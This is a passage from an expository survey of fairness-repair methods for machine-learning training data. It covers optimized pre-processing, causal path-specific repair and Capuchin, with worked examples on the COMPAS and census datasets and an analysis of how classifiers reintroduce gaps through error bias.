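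minimize the distance between the distributions of (Z′, Y′) and (Z, Y), subject to

|P(Y′ = y | group 1) / P(Y′ = y | group 2) − 1| ≤ ε for both outcomes and every pair of groups, and

average distortion ≤ a set limit for every type of record.

Distortion is a penalty that the user assigns to each possible change to a record. Without a limit on distortion, the program could replace every record with a random draw from the whole population. This would remove every link with the group and leave the overall distribution intact, but each person's new record would be unrelated to that person. Setting the limit separately for each type of record also prevents the program from keeping the average distortion low while drastically changing the records of a few unusual people.

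The problem is convex, so a standard solver can find the best table or establish that no table meets the constraints. The user can also set the bound directly, which λ does not allow. If the ratio of two rates is at most 1 + ε, their difference is at most ε times the smaller rate, so setting ε = τ always keeps the difference within τ, though it is stricter than necessary when the rates are low. The user could instead constrain the difference itself, and the problem would still be convex.

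Calmon and colleagues tried this on about 5,000 records that the news organization ProPublica released after investigating COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool used in American courts. The label is whether a person reoffended, so here a lower rate is better. They treated race and sex together as the protected attribute and set ε = 0.1.

| Group | Recorded as reoffending, original data | After transformation |
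|---|---|---|
| African-American men | 59.3% | 40.4% |
| Caucasian men | 43.0% | 40.4% |
| African-American women | 39.3% | 39.3% |
| Caucasian women | 36.7% | 36.7% |

The largest gap fell from 22.6 points to 3.7. The rates moved only downwards because Calmon and colleagues set a penalty of 10,000 for changing "did not reoffend" to "reoffended", and 2 for the reverse. To reach 40.4%, the program had to change the records of about a third of the African-American men recorded as reoffending to "did not reoffend". It also moved some people under 25 into the 25–45 age group. As with reweighing, whether these changes correct or distort the data depends on whether the original records are biased, for example by unequal policing. Calmon and colleagues decline to comment on the social side of the question.

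Sometimes no table satisfies the limits on both the gap (ε) and the distortion. Halving the permitted distortion from 0.5 to 0.25 left the problem with no solution for ε below about 0.2. The user then has to accept a larger gap or larger changes to individual records.

The experiment on census data set ε = 0.15 and allowed only small changes to age and education. The optimization raised the share of high incomes among women, most strongly for educated older women and younger women with eight years of schooling, and lowered the share among men by much less. The distance between the old and new distributions was 0.014, on a scale where 2 means no overlap.

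These figures describe the edited data. Calmon and colleagues also trained classifiers on such data and tested them on new people for the conference version of the paper, *Optimized Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention*. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. The remaining disparity was close to the chosen ε of 0.05 or 0.1, though it sometimes exceeded it. With logistic regression, every AUC they plot lies between roughly 0.67 and 0.72 on the ProPublica data and between 0.76 and 0.82 on the census data, so the transformation lowered the AUC by at most about 0.05 or 0.06. An older method called learned fair representations, which replaces records with learned codes, lost less accuracy on the ProPublica data. On the census data, it barely reduced the disparity at its recommended settings.

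Simply deleting sex from the census data also reduced the disparity considerably in this test, whereas in Kamiran and Calders's it made the gap slightly larger. This is probably because Calmon and colleagues kept only age and education as other attributes, and neither reveals sex the way household role does. They had to keep the number of columns small because each added column multiplies the number of probabilities in the table. Even the ProPublica version, with three attributes besides race and sex, needs 5,184 probabilities, since there are 36 types of record in each of four groups and each type can be changed to any of the 36 or left as it is.

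More columns also weaken the guarantee for new people, because estimating from n records adds disparity that grows with the number of possible records. This extra disparity shrinks roughly in proportion to √(log n / n). The guarantee also requires a classifier that reproduces the probabilities in the edited data and is allowed to use the protected attribute. If the law forbids that use, the guarantee generally fails, and adding the constraint that would restore it makes the optimization problem non-convex.

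A classifier that reproduces the probabilities in the edited data can still discriminate when it has to output a yes or no. Suppose every man has a 51% chance of a positive label in that data and every woman a 49% chance. This satisfies ε = 0.05, but a classifier that accepts everyone above 50% will accept all the men and none of the women.

### Tailoring the data to one prediction task

A lender's decisions can be independent of sex even if the applicants' attributes are not. For example, shoe size reveals a good deal about sex, but including it in a loan file does no harm if the classifier ignores it. Sohn, Lin and Song (2026), in *Task-tailored Pre-processing*, therefore argue that methods like Feldman and colleagues' destroy more information than necessary. They measure dependence by the Hirschfeld–Gebelein–Rényi correlation, ρ, which is the highest correlation between any function of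 one set of variables and any function of another. It is zero only if the two sets are independent. Because a prediction is a function of the attributes, its ρ with the protected attribute can't exceed that of the attributes, so making the predictions independent of the protected attribute is a weaker requirement than making the attributes independent of it.

Sohn and colleagues train a neural network to rewrite the attributes, and if the user allows it the labels, while a second network learns to predict the new labels from the new attributes. The first network minimizes

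prediction error + w × ρ(predictions, C),

where w is the weight given to fairness, and limits on how far the attributes and labels may move keep the new data close to the old. A third network estimates ρ during training.

The publisher of the data then releases them to users who train models of their own. Sohn and colleagues prove a lower limit on the reduction in ρ that such a user will get. It equals the reduction in the publisher's own model minus three deductions:

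- how much more the publisher's model depended on the group than the user's model did on the original data
- the distance √(2 − 2ρ) between the two models' predictions on the new data
- a term that grows with the permitted changes and with any shortfall in the user's accuracy, divided by w.

The proof assumes that the publisher's network is flexible enough to imitate the user's model. It also assumes that small changes in the inputs cause only limited changes in the predictions, which is not true of models built from decision trees. A user may derive new columns from the released ones, but the guarantee no longer holds if the user adds outside data.

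The limit is also loose. On the census data, predictions with the same rates as the labels would have a correlation of about 0.21 with sex, so no method could remove more than 0.21 from them. Even if the other two deductions are zero, the theorem guarantees a benefit only when the distance between the models is below 0.21, which requires their predictions to correlate at about 0.98. Two models whose predictions correlate at 0.90 are 0.45 apart, so the theorem guarantees no benefit for them. It explains why the benefit should carry over to similar models, but a publisher could not use it to promise a bound of 0.05.

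The experiments are more encouraging. Sohn and colleagues trained five types of model on the census data and on two newer datasets from the American Community Survey. Their method generally gave a slightly better trade-off between AUC and the difference in positive rates than four other pre-processing methods, including Kamiran and Calders's reweighing. Reweighing did well with boosted decision trees and worse with the other models. Reweighing came last on an overall score, but that score, like the one Saini and colleagues used, penalizes methods with only one setting.

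Predictive performance fell noticeably where the task was hard. In one of the newer datasets, the task is to predict whether a person has public health insurance, with disability as the protected attribute. With the labels unchanged and the largest permitted changes to the attributes, a random forest's AUC fell from 0.727 to 0.678 and a neural network's from 0.725 to 0.658. Allowing changes to the labels too raised the AUCs to 0.762 and 0.748, but these scores measure agreement with the edited labels, and Sohn and colleagues acknowledge that training on edited labels makes predictions of the real ones worse.

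They also edited photographs of celebrities for a model that detects blond hair, aiming for equalized odds between men and women. A smaller network trained on the edited photographs had an error-rate disparity of about 0.11, down from 0.34, while its AUC fell only from 0.981 to 0.971. An earlier method, which edits images to suit one already trained model, improved that model but did not reliably improve the smaller network. This is the best evidence that training the editor and the predictor together helps users the publisher doesn't know.

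Sohn and colleagues also compared their method with two in-processing methods, one of which trains a neural network with a similar penalty on ρ. The in-processing methods had slightly better trade-off curves overall, which Sohn and colleagues find unsurprising because in-processing adjusts the model that makes the decisions, whereas a publisher can influence that model only through the data. An engineer who controls the training has little reason to rewrite the attributes instead.

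### When a publisher would still clean the data

None of these methods models the causes of the gap, so, like reweighing, they remove justified and unjustified differences together. A full repair of income, for example, makes the same changes whether men earn more because of unequal pay for equal work or because of longer working hours. In the public insurance data, much of the difference that the method removes comes from the programmes' own rules, because disability can qualify Americans for Medicare and Medicaid.

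An engineer can exempt a column that seems legitimate. Calmon and colleagues also suggest applying the limit separately within each department or other relevant category, as local massaging does, though they leave this and the study of causes to future work. Either choice requires a judgment about causes, which none of the three methods helps the engineer make.

A publisher that cannot control how its data will be used may still want to clean the data before release. Recipients may lack the skill or the will to train a fair model, or they may run an old system that nobody can modify. Sohn and colleagues overstate the case when they argue that a publisher can protect people whatever the recipient's ethics or competence. Recipients must put every new person's record through the same transformation before using the model, and the transformation requires the protected attribute. Sohn and colleagues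 also mention this step as an obstacle.

The arrangement suits an organization that supplies both the training data and the later records, such as a credit bureau that sells past files to lenders and then reports on each new applicant. The bureau could transform both without disclosing anyone's sex or race. It would still have to tell lenders that the incomes and ages have been altered, since a lender who used them to check an individual's circumstances would be relying on false information.

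## Removing only the causal effects judged unjustified

Suppose a regulator allows a bank to refuse loans because of low income, even if this means refusing more Black applicants, but not because of race or neighbourhood. An engineer then has to work out how much of the racial gap in refusals comes from each cause and remove only the unjustified part.

### Measuring each path

In *A Causal Framework*, Zhang and colleagues developed a method for removing only the unjustified effects. In the loan graph described earlier, they count race's direct path to the decision as direct discrimination, its path through postcode as indirect discrimination, and its path through income as justified. They call postcode a redlining attribute, meaning one whose use the lender cannot justify.

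Here are some invented numbers for this graph. In postcode A live 80% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants, and everyone else lives in postcode B. High incomes go to 60% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants. The bank approves an application with probability

0.20 + 0.10 (if white) + 0.20 (if in postcode A) + 0.40 (if income is high).

It therefore approves 70% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants, a gap of 0.28.

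A path-specific effect is the change in the outcome when a change of group has consequences only along chosen arrows. Each of the following effects takes the Black applicants as they are and changes one thing:

- **Direct effect.** The bank treats them as white, and their postcodes and incomes stay the same. Everyone's chance rises by 0.10, so the effect is 0.10.
- **Postcode effect.** They have white applicants' postcodes, so the share living in A rises from 30% to 80%. The effect is 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.10.
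- **Income effect.** They have white applicants' incomes. The effect is 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.08.

In general, the direct effect is

Σ P(z | c-) × [P(Y = positive | c+, z) − P(Y = positive | c-, z)],

where z runs over the combinations of postcode and income. The postcode effect is

Σ P(income | c-) × [P(postcode | c+) − P(postcode | c-)] × P(Y = positive | c-, postcode, income).

The three effects add up to the gap here because the bank's rule is a sum. If a high income helped white applicants more than Black ones, part of the gap would come from the combination of race and income, and the three effects would no longer add up to the total.

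### Changing only the decision's probabilities

To repair the data, Zhang and colleagues change only one part of the model, the table of probabilities P(Y | race, postcode, income). They leave the distribution of race, postcode and income alone. The new table solves this problem:

minimize Σ [P′(v) − P(v)]², subject to

direct effect ≤ τ and postcode effect ≤ τ, in both directions,

where v runs over every combination of race, postcode, income and outcome, and the new entries must be valid probabilities. "In both directions" means that a second pair of constraints starts from the white applicants and limits what they would gain if they were Black. This is meant to prevent reverse discrimination. The constraints are linear and the objective is a convex quadratic function, so a standard solver finds the best table quickly. Zhang and colleagues then draw a new dataset from the modified model,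 which means that the new records describe artificial people.

With equal numbers of Black and white applicants and τ = 0.05, the solution for the loan example is as follows.

| Postcode and income | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, high | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| A, low | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| B, high | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
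| B, low | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

The direct and postcode effects are now both exactly 0.05. But the overall gap has only fallen from 0.28 to 0.27, and both groups get slightly fewer loans than before.

This happens because the direct effect is an average over the combinations in which Black applicants are common. Of the Black applicants, 42% have low incomes and live in B, compared with 8% of the white applicants. Refusing more of those few white applicants greatly reduces the measured effect while changing little of the data. But nearly half of the white applicants have high incomes and live in A, and their advantage over similar Black applicants has grown from 0.10 to 0.20.

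The problem appears when one starts from the white applicants instead, who would lose 0.15 if the bank treated them as Black, up from 0.10 before the repair. The second pair of constraints does not prevent this because it limits only their gains. An engineer could also limit their losses to τ, and the optimization would still be a quadratic program. Zhang and colleagues report only effects that start from the disadvantaged group, so one cannot tell from their results whether this happens in real data.

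### When the data cannot separate two paths

Suppose race affects education, which affects the loan decision both directly and through where people live. Race then influences the decision along a justified path (race → education → loan) and an unjustified one (race → education → postcode → loan). To measure the effect along the second path alone, the bank must see a Black applicant's actual education, but the postcode he would have with the education he would have received as a white person. This requires knowing the same person's education under two races, which no dataset records.

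Education is a recanting witness in this graph. An attribute is a recanting witness if a path from the protected attribute leads to it and then continues to the outcome by at least two routes, one whose effect is wanted and one whose effect is not.

An extreme example shows why more data would not help. Half of each racial group has a degree, all graduates live in A and everyone else in B, and the bank lends only to graduates in A. Two explanations fit these facts:

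- Race never affects anyone's education. Black applicants would then have had the same postcodes if they had been white, and the effect of the unjustified path is zero.
- Race reverses everyone's education, so that each Black graduate would have had no degree as a white person, and the other way round. With the postcodes they would have had as white people, all Black graduates live in B and all the others live in A. Nobody qualifies for a loan, and the approval rate falls from 50% to zero.

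Both explanations produce the same records. Makhlouf and colleagues define a causal quantity as unidentifiable in this situation, where two models share a graph and all observable probabilities but give different values for the quantity.

The direct effect never has this problem, because no other attribute lies on the direct path. When the indirect effect has it, Zhang and colleagues delete arrows into the decision until no path from the witness to the decision passes through a redlining attribute. In the example, they would delete the arrow from postcode to loan. This removes the postcode's influence entirely instead of reducing it to τ, and it can remove justified influences too. If postcode also affected income, they would have to delete the arrow from income to loan, and the repaired labels would no longer depend on income.

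### Results on the two census datasets

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on the Adult income data from earlier sections and on the Dutch census data. They used a standard algorithm to learn each causal graph from statistical independences in the data. They also imposed a time order, with sex and age first, education and marital status second, and attributes such as occupation last. In both datasets, sex was the protected attribute and marital status the only redlining attribute. The bound was τ = 0.05.

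| Dataset | Direct effect, before | After | Effect through marital status, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.025 | 0.013 | 0.175 | 0.049 |
| Dutch census | 0.220 | 0.050 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

These effects help explain why deleting the column for sex halved the gap in Kamiran and Calders's experiment on the Dutch data but did nothing on the Adult data. Deletion blocks only the direct path, and in the Adult data almost all of the effect runs through other columns.

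Salimi, Howe and Suciu (2019), in *Data Management for Causal Algorithmic Fairness*, also analysed the Adult data and found a similar pattern. In the raw data, 30% of men and 11% of women have high incomes. When they adjusted for the attributes through which sex could indirectly affect income, the figures were 11% for men and 10% for women. Marital status accounted for most of the indirect influence, followed by education.

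They also found a probable flaw in the data. The income column appears to come from tax forms, and for a married couple who file jointly it could give the household's income. The data also contain more married men than married women. Some of the 0.175 may therefore reflect how the census recorded income, and removing that part would not correct unfair treatment.

Zhang and colleagues then trained classifiers on repaired Adult data and measured the effects in predictions for people not in the training data. They compared their method with Feldman and colleagues' attribute repair and Žliobaitė and colleagues' two local methods. These results are for a support vector machine, and those for a decision tree were almost identical.

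| Repair | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path-specific removal | 0.023 | 0.041 | 80.5% |
| Attribute repair | 0.005 | 0.167 | 81.5% |
| Local massaging | −0.124 | 0.271 | 76.8% |
| Local preferential sampling | −0.051 | 0.192 | 76.6% |

Only path-specific removal kept both the direct and indirect effects within the bound. The local methods left a larger indirect effect than the original data had, introduced a direct effect against men, and were barely more accurate than predicting a low income for everyone.

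Attribute repair's accuracy is about a point higher, but its indirect effect is four times as large and close to the original 0.175. The test did not measure attribute repair's accuracy at an indirect effect of 0.04, so the accuracies do not show which method has the better trade-off. Zhang and colleagues also give no accuracy for a classifier trained on the original data.

Attribute repair may also have been at a disadvantage. Zhang and colleagues chose the setting that brought the indirect effect in the training data to 0.050, but the effect rose to 0.167 in the predictions. They describe repairing only the training data, whereas Feldman and colleagues' method also requires repairing each new person's attributes. Training a classifier on repaired attributes and then applying it to unrepaired ones could well produce such a difference.

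### Adding and deleting rows

Path-specific removal requires a complete causal graph. *Capuchin* (Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) only requires the user to sort the attributes into admissible ones, through which the protected attribute may legitimately affect the decision, and inadmissible ones. The system then adds or deletes rows of the training data.

The aim is what they call justifiable fairness. A classifier has this property if, for every set of attributes K that contains all the admissible ones, and for all values k,

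P(Ŷ = positive | do(c+), do(K = k)) = P(Ŷ = positive | do(c-), do(K = k)).

Under this standard, changing a person's group makes no difference to the chance of a positive prediction when the admissible attributes are fixed, regardless of which other attributes are also fixed. A classifier meets the standard if every causal path from the protected attribute to the prediction passes through an admissible attribute.

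This rule differs from Zhang and colleagues' on mixed paths. Suppose race affects postcode, postcode affects income, and income affects the loan decision. Zhang and colleagues count this path as discrimination because it contains postcode, a redlining attribute, whereas Salimi and colleagues allow it because it contains income, an admissible one. A bank could therefore satisfy Capuchin's standard while rejecting applicants for low incomes that resulted from living in a poor neighbourhood.

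Salimi and colleagues prove that no graph is needed if the training labels are independent of the inadmissible attributes, including the protected one, given the admissible attributes. A classifier trained on such data will be justifiably fair if it uses all the admissible attributes and closely approximates the probabilities in the data.

The ten job applicants from the first section are a small example, with job type as the admissible attribute and sex as the only inadmissible one. The outcome is already independent of sex among the board and education applicants. In healthcare, the employer hired one man and one woman and rejected one man. Any one of three single changes would make outcome and sex independent there.

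| Change to the data | Men hired | Women hired | Overall gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a rejected woman in healthcare | 4 of 5 | 2 of 6 | 0.47 |
| Delete the rejected man | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 0.60 |
| Delete the hired woman | 4 of 5 | 1 of 4 | 0.55 |

Each repair widens the overall gap from 0.40, because the only imbalance within a type of job was against a man. Capuchin minimizes the number of changes, and the three repairs are equally good by that criterion, although they leave quite different data.

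Finding the smallest repair is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Salimi and colleagues translate it into a maximum satisfiability problem, for which specialised solvers exist. The solver must meet a set of requirements that encode the independence condition, while deleting and adding as few rows as possible. The user can choose to enforce only some of the independence requirements, which gives a partial repair.

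A simpler version, independent coupling, calculates the new probabilities directly. Within each combination of admissible attributes a, it sets

P′(outcome, inadmissible attributes | a) = P(outcome | a) × P(inadmissible attributes | a).

Independent coupling is Kamiran and Calders's reweighing carried out separately for each combination, except that it can also create a missing case, such as the rejected woman in healthcare, while reweighing can only change the weight of existing cases.

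### What Capuchin achieved

On the Adult data, Salimi and colleagues treated marital status as inadmissible and attributes such as occupation, education, age and working hours as admissible. They measured discrimination as the ratio between the odds of a positive prediction for men and for women with the same admissible attributes, where 1 means no difference.

All versions of Capuchin reduced discrimination for all three types of classifier tested. The partial repair removed almost half of it and lowered accuracy by only one percentage point. The repairs reduced discrimination about as much as deleting sex and marital status did, but with much higher accuracy. Salimi and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy to enforcing independence only approximately. The remaining discrimination was mostly not statistically significant and generally favoured women.

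None of these results can be compared directly with a bound of 0.05. If a classifier accepts 10% of men and 5% of women, the gap is 0.05 and the odds ratio is 2.1. If it accepts 52.5% and 47.5%, the gap is still 0.05 but the odds ratio is 1.2. Capuchin has no setting for τ, so a user who needs to meet a bound on an effect has to repair the data, train a classifier and measure the result.

In a second experiment, on the COMPAS data, Salimi and colleagues found that closing the overall gap can create new differences between similar people. When they applied the methods of Feldman and colleagues and of Calmon and colleagues, the two races' positive rates became more similar, but the classifiers began to treat people differently by race even when they had the same number of convictions and severity of charge. In some cases this difference was small enough to be due to chance. The test was also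 somewhat unfair to both methods, because Salimi and colleagues repaired only the training data.

The same measure can detect bias in a system whose workings are secret. Among defendants with similar convictions and charges, the odds ratio between the races was 0.7 to 0.9 for actual reoffending and 0.3 to 0.5 for the COMPAS score. Salimi and colleagues conclude that the score overstated Black defendants' odds of reoffending by a factor of nearly two.

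*Through the Data Management Lens* (Islam, Fariha and colleagues, 2021) tested both causal repairs alongside other methods on three datasets. Salimi was one of the researchers, so the test of Capuchin was not fully independent. The causal repairs reduced the total causal effect of the protected attribute on every dataset. Non-causal methods changed it unpredictably and often increased it.

But the total effect includes the part that the user considers justified, so a lower value does not show that a repair removed the right part. As the first section explained, the total effect equals the raw gap when nothing in the graph causes the protected attribute. In that case, a non-causal method that closes the gap in predictions also removes the total effect. Non-causal methods that aim for equal error rates can leave the gap open or widen it, which may account for some of the increases.

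### What can go wrong with the assumptions

Both repairs depend on a judgment about which influences are legitimate. In the Adult experiments, the researchers accepted that women may earn less because of their education and occupation. Islam and colleagues point out that this "may in itself be a bias we want to eliminate". Treating occupation as inadmissible would change the amount of discrimination measured in the same data.

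An attribute can also be put in the wrong category by oversight. Salimi and colleagues describe a college with two departments that admit people based only on their qualifications.

| Department | Women admitted | Men admitted |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 100% |
| B | 20% | 44% |

Half of the women and half of the men are qualified, but they are spread differently across the departments. For instance, only a few men apply to A, and all of them are qualified. Sex affects admission only through the choice of department, so the college is justifiably fair if department is admissible. Yet the data fail Capuchin's independence condition, because men and women in the same department have different admission rates. The condition is sufficient for fairness but not necessary. If the records omit qualifications, or the user forgets to mark them as admissible, Capuchin will repair the data even though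 the college is already fair by Capuchin's own definition.

Hidden causes can lead to similar errors in path-specific removal. Imagine a bank that bases its decisions only on savings, which the data do not record. Half of each racial group has savings. All white applicants live in postcode A, but Black applicants can live there only if they have savings. Among the residents of A, the bank therefore approves every Black applicant and half of the white ones. An analyst who sees only race and postcode will conclude that the bank favours Black applicants, although it ignores race.

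The graph may be wrong even without hidden causes. Learning it takes time that grows exponentially with the number of attributes and their values, so Zhang and colleagues reduced every attribute in the Adult data to two values. Suppose they split working hours at 40 a week and, among people who work more than that, men average 55 hours and women 45. Some of the men's higher pay then comes from longer hours, but the two-valued attribute doesn't record that difference, so the model counts its effect as part of another path, probably the direct one. Coarse categories can also hide discrimination. When Salimi and colleagues used a version of the COMPAS data with fewer categories, the racial difference in the labels was no longer statistically significant.

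Finally, the guarantees require a classifier that reproduces the probabilities in the repaired data. Capuchin's condition has an advantage here if the repair enforces it exactly, because men and women with the same admissible attributes then have the same probability of a positive label and fall on the same side of any cut-off. A repair that allows a difference of up to τ can leave them on opposite sides, as in the earlier example of 51% and 49% chances.

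Real classifiers only approximate the probabilities, some better than others. When Islam and colleagues combined pre-processing methods with five types of classifier on the Adult data, both accuracy and fairness varied considerably with the classifier.

Capuchin's guarantee for new people also requires that, among people with the same admissible attributes, inadmissible attributes have the same distribution in the new data as in the repaired data. Independent coupling preserves this distribution. The satisfiability version preserves it only approximately, so its guarantee is weaker, although it gave a better balance between accuracy and fairness on the Adult data.

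### Repair when relevant attributes are missing

An inadmissible attribute may contain legitimate information that no other column records. *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space* (Zheng, Jiang and Tan, 2026) gives the example of a town that depends on one factory. News that the factory will close makes every resident more likely to default on a loan, whatever they earn now. A lender can learn this from the postcode, but a repair that blocks the postcode's influence removes the information.

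Their method, published in March 2026, tries to keep such information by adding an unrecorded attribute L to the model. L influences both the inadmissible attributes and the label, and it is independent of the protected attribute. In the factory town, it would stand for local economic conditions. The method has four steps:

1. Find the inadmissible attributes that have a direct link to the label, and delete all arrows from protected and inadmissible attributes to the label.
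2. Divide the attributes found in step 1 into two groups that are as independent of each other as possible, given the remaining attributes. Delete any arrows between the groups, and add arrows from L to both groups and to the label.
3. Estimate L by repeating two calculations until the results settle: the probability of each value of L for every record, and the model's probabilities given those values.
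4. Draw a new dataset from the model and discard L.

The division in step 2 makes the estimate of L meaningful. If L affected only one group of attributes and the label, many versions of L could fit the data equally well. With two separate groups and the label, the data generally determine L uniquely, apart from the names of its values, as long as L does not have too many values.

Zheng and colleagues tested the method on the Adult data, the COMPAS data and Census-KDD, a larger census dataset with 196,130 records. In one test, they removed useful attributes at random, one each from Adult and COMPAS and six from Census-KDD. In another, they kept the attributes but marked the same number of them as inadmissible, as a cautious user might do with a postcode. They measured discrimination with Salimi and colleagues' odds ratio and predictive performance with AUC.

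| Test | Result | Adult | COMPAS | Census-KDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes removed | Reduction in discrimination | 75% | 50% | 83% |
| | Loss of AUC | 0.4% | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Attributes marked inadmissible | Reduction in discrimination | 80% | 46% | 77% |
| | Loss of AUC | 0.2% | 0.5% | 4.2% |

Predictive performance was clearly better than with earlier repairs, including two versions of Capuchin. The satisfiability version of Capuchin did not finish on Census-KDD within 24 hours. Zheng and colleagues suspect that discrimination fell less on the COMPAS data because the dataset is small and race is closely connected with the useful information in it. When they drew a larger artificial dataset from the same model, a neural network trained on it discriminated less.

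L must be independent of the protected attribute, which limits what it can recover. If most residents of the factory town are Black, the risk from the closure is higher for Black applicants on average, and L can represent only the part of that risk unrelated to race. Zheng and colleagues confirmed that their estimates of L had almost no statistical connection with race or sex, but this mainly shows that the method enforced the independence it assumed.

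A signal can also be independent of race and still be illegitimate. If lenders had refused people from certain postcodes because they disliked students, L could capture that prejudice and keep it in the repaired labels. Users couldn't check for this by inspecting a column, because L is not in the original data and the method discards it at the end.

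## When clean training data still produces a biased classifier: the two-phase method

Every repair described so far edits the training data and then trains a classifier on it with an ordinary learning algorithm. Kamiran and Calders thought it "likely" that fairer data would lead to fairer predictions, and in their experiments it mostly did. But a decision tree trained on census data with no gap still had a gap of 3.32% in its predictions. In *Achieving Non-Discrimination in Prediction*, Zhang and colleagues work out where this remaining gap comes from and how large it can be for people who weren't in the training data.

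### The gap that a classifier adds

A classifier usually makes some mistakes even on its own training data. Within each group, the number of positive predictions equals the number of positive labels, plus the false positives (negative label, positive prediction), minus the false negatives (positive label, negative prediction). Let FP₊ and FN₊ be the false positives and false negatives in c+ as shares of everyone in c+, and FP₋ and FN₋ the same for c-. Dividing by the size of each group and subtracting one group from the other gives

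gap in predictions = gap in labels + (FP₊ − FN₊) − (FP₋ − FN₋).

Zhang and colleagues call the part that the classifier adds its error bias.

After relabelling, three of the five male job applicants and three of the five female applicants have the label "hired". If the classifier wrongly hires one man and wrongly rejects one woman, it hires four men and two women. The error bias is (0.2 − 0) − (0 − 0.2) = 0.40, so the original gap is back. If the two mistakes are on the man and the woman whose labels the engineer changed, the classifier has reproduced the ten original labels.

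This can happen even when the classifier doesn't use sex. For example, a decision tree might look only at the type of job and give everyone in a category the majority label. After relabelling, all four board applicants have positive labels, while two of the three applicants in healthcare and two of the three in education have negative ones. The tree therefore hires only the board applicants, who are three of the five men and one of the five women. The gap is again 0.40, this time because of two false negatives among the women.

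The errors favour men in both cases because a classifier that looks for general patterns treats the new labels as noise, whether they belong to women or men. A relabelled woman, for example, resembles other applicants whose labels are still negative. Kamiran and Calders found larger gaps with stable classifiers, which fits this explanation.

Errors can also cancel. If the groups are the same size and a classifier wrongly hires one man and one woman, the error bias is zero. If it makes more mistakes in women's favour, the error bias is negative and may shrink a gap in the labels. So an engineer can't judge the data and the classifier separately. A gap of 0.04 in the labels and an error bias of 0.04 are each within a bound of 0.05, but together they produce a gap of 0.08 in the predictions.

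Accuracy limits the error bias, though not by much. The error bias can't exceed the sum of the two groups' error rates, so with groups of equal size, a classifier that is right 90% of the time could have an error bias of up to 0.20. Accuracy would have to reach 97.5% to guarantee an error bias of at most 0.05.

In *An exploration of algorithmic discrimination in data and classification*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2018) tested how much real classifiers discriminate after training on clean data. They replaced the labels in four datasets with the predictions of an existing fairness method, trained five types of classifier on the new labels, and measured the gap between men and women in the classifiers' predictions for the same records.

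| Dataset | Gap in the new labels | Gaps in the five classifiers' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.007 | 0.092 to 0.248 |
| Canadian census | 0.034 | 0.028 to 0.045 |
| German credit | 0.141 | 0.000 to 0.054 |
| COMPAS | 0.097 | 0.095 to 0.109 |

The Adult data had the fairest labels but produced the least fair classifiers, even though the classifiers were wrong about only 7% to 11% of the records. On the German data, the classifiers' errors instead removed most of the gap between groups. The classifiers were tested on the same records they were trained on, so differences between the training data and new data can't explain these results.

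The experiment shows that a very small gap in the labels is a poor guide to the predictions of a classifier that makes even a moderate number of mistakes. Liu and colleagues go further and conclude that the gap in the data and the gap in the predictions are independent. That is too strong, because the two gaps differ by exactly the error bias, and in two of the four datasets they were nearly equal.

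### Turning scores into decisions

Even the most accurate possible classifier can have error bias. In the earlier example, where men had a 51% chance of a positive label and women a 49% chance, that classifier accepts all the men and none of the women. False positives make up 49% of the men and false negatives make up 49% of the women, so the error bias is 0.98. Adding the original gap of 0.02 in the labels gives a gap of 1 in the predictions.

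Plecko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, use these same percentages to introduce what they call bias amplification. Their central quantity is the margin complement, the amount by which rounding changes a person's score:

margin complement = decision (1 or 0) − score.

The margin complement, which is the decision minus the score, is 0.49 for a man with a score of 0.51 and −0.49 for a woman with a score of 0.49. The gap in decisions equals the gap in average scores plus the difference between the groups' average margin complements. When the scores match the true probabilities, a group's average margin complement equals its false positives minus its false negatives, so the difference between the groups is the error bias.

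Plecko and Bareinboim also divide the effect of rounding among the causal paths from the protected attribute to the decision. A variation on one of their examples shows why this is useful. Suppose half of the women and 60% of the men who apply to a firm have a PhD. In the past the firm hired applicants at these rates:

| | Without a PhD | With a PhD | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 10% | 60% | 35% |
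| Men | 30% | 80% | 60% |

Of the 0.25 gap between men and women, 0.20 is a direct preference for men with the same qualifications, and 0.05 arises because more men have PhDs. A classifier that hires everyone whose chance of being hired exceeds 50% will hire all the applicants with a PhD and nobody else. This removes the direct preference and reduces the gap to 0.10, but the part due to PhDs doubles from 0.05 to 0.10. Someone who considers the PhD requirement unjustified would say that rounding the chances to yes-or-no decisions made things worse.

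In Plecko and Bareinboim's published version, rounding widens the gap along both paths. But their formula seems to assume that the qualification is measured on a continuous scale, and it does not hold for a PhD, which a person either has or lacks.

They also found amplification in real data. For US government employees in 2018, they predicted who earned more than the median salary of $50,000, and imagined a department that gave a starting bonus to anyone with a predicted chance above 50%. Men already had an advantage through the direct path, and rounding added to it. In the COMPAS data, they could not distinguish the direct effect of race on actual reoffending from zero, but race did have a direct effect on the COMPAS score. Converting the score into a yes-or-no decision contributed to the disparity along every path.

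American law allows some practices that disadvantage a group if the business needs them. Plecko and Bareinboim argue that this leaves a question open for automated decisions. If men more often have a qualification that the job requires, a classifier's scores may reflect the difference, but regulators would still have to decide whether rounding the scores into decisions may enlarge it. The two researchers call the standard that forbids this weak business necessity and the one that permits it strong business necessity. An engineer with a bound on a path-specific effect needs to know which standard applies, because a repair that brings the effect within the bound in the data can still leave it outside the bound in the decisions.

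### Why changing only the labels makes a guarantee easier

Relabelling leaves the attributes of the people in the training data unchanged, so they are still those of real applicants. When the gap in the edited labels is added to the classifier's error bias, the edited labels cancel out, leaving the share of men who get a positive prediction minus the share of women who do. New applicants come from the same population, so this difference is a fair estimate of the gap among them, apart from sampling error.

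Zhang and colleagues make the same argument with a causal model, in which one equation determines each attribute and another determines the label. A classifier replaces the label equation. How the engineer changed that equation during the repair makes no difference, because the finished system no longer uses it. But new people's attributes still come from the original equations. If the engineer changed the attributes in the training data, then they measured the classifier's gap on a different population from the one it will classify.

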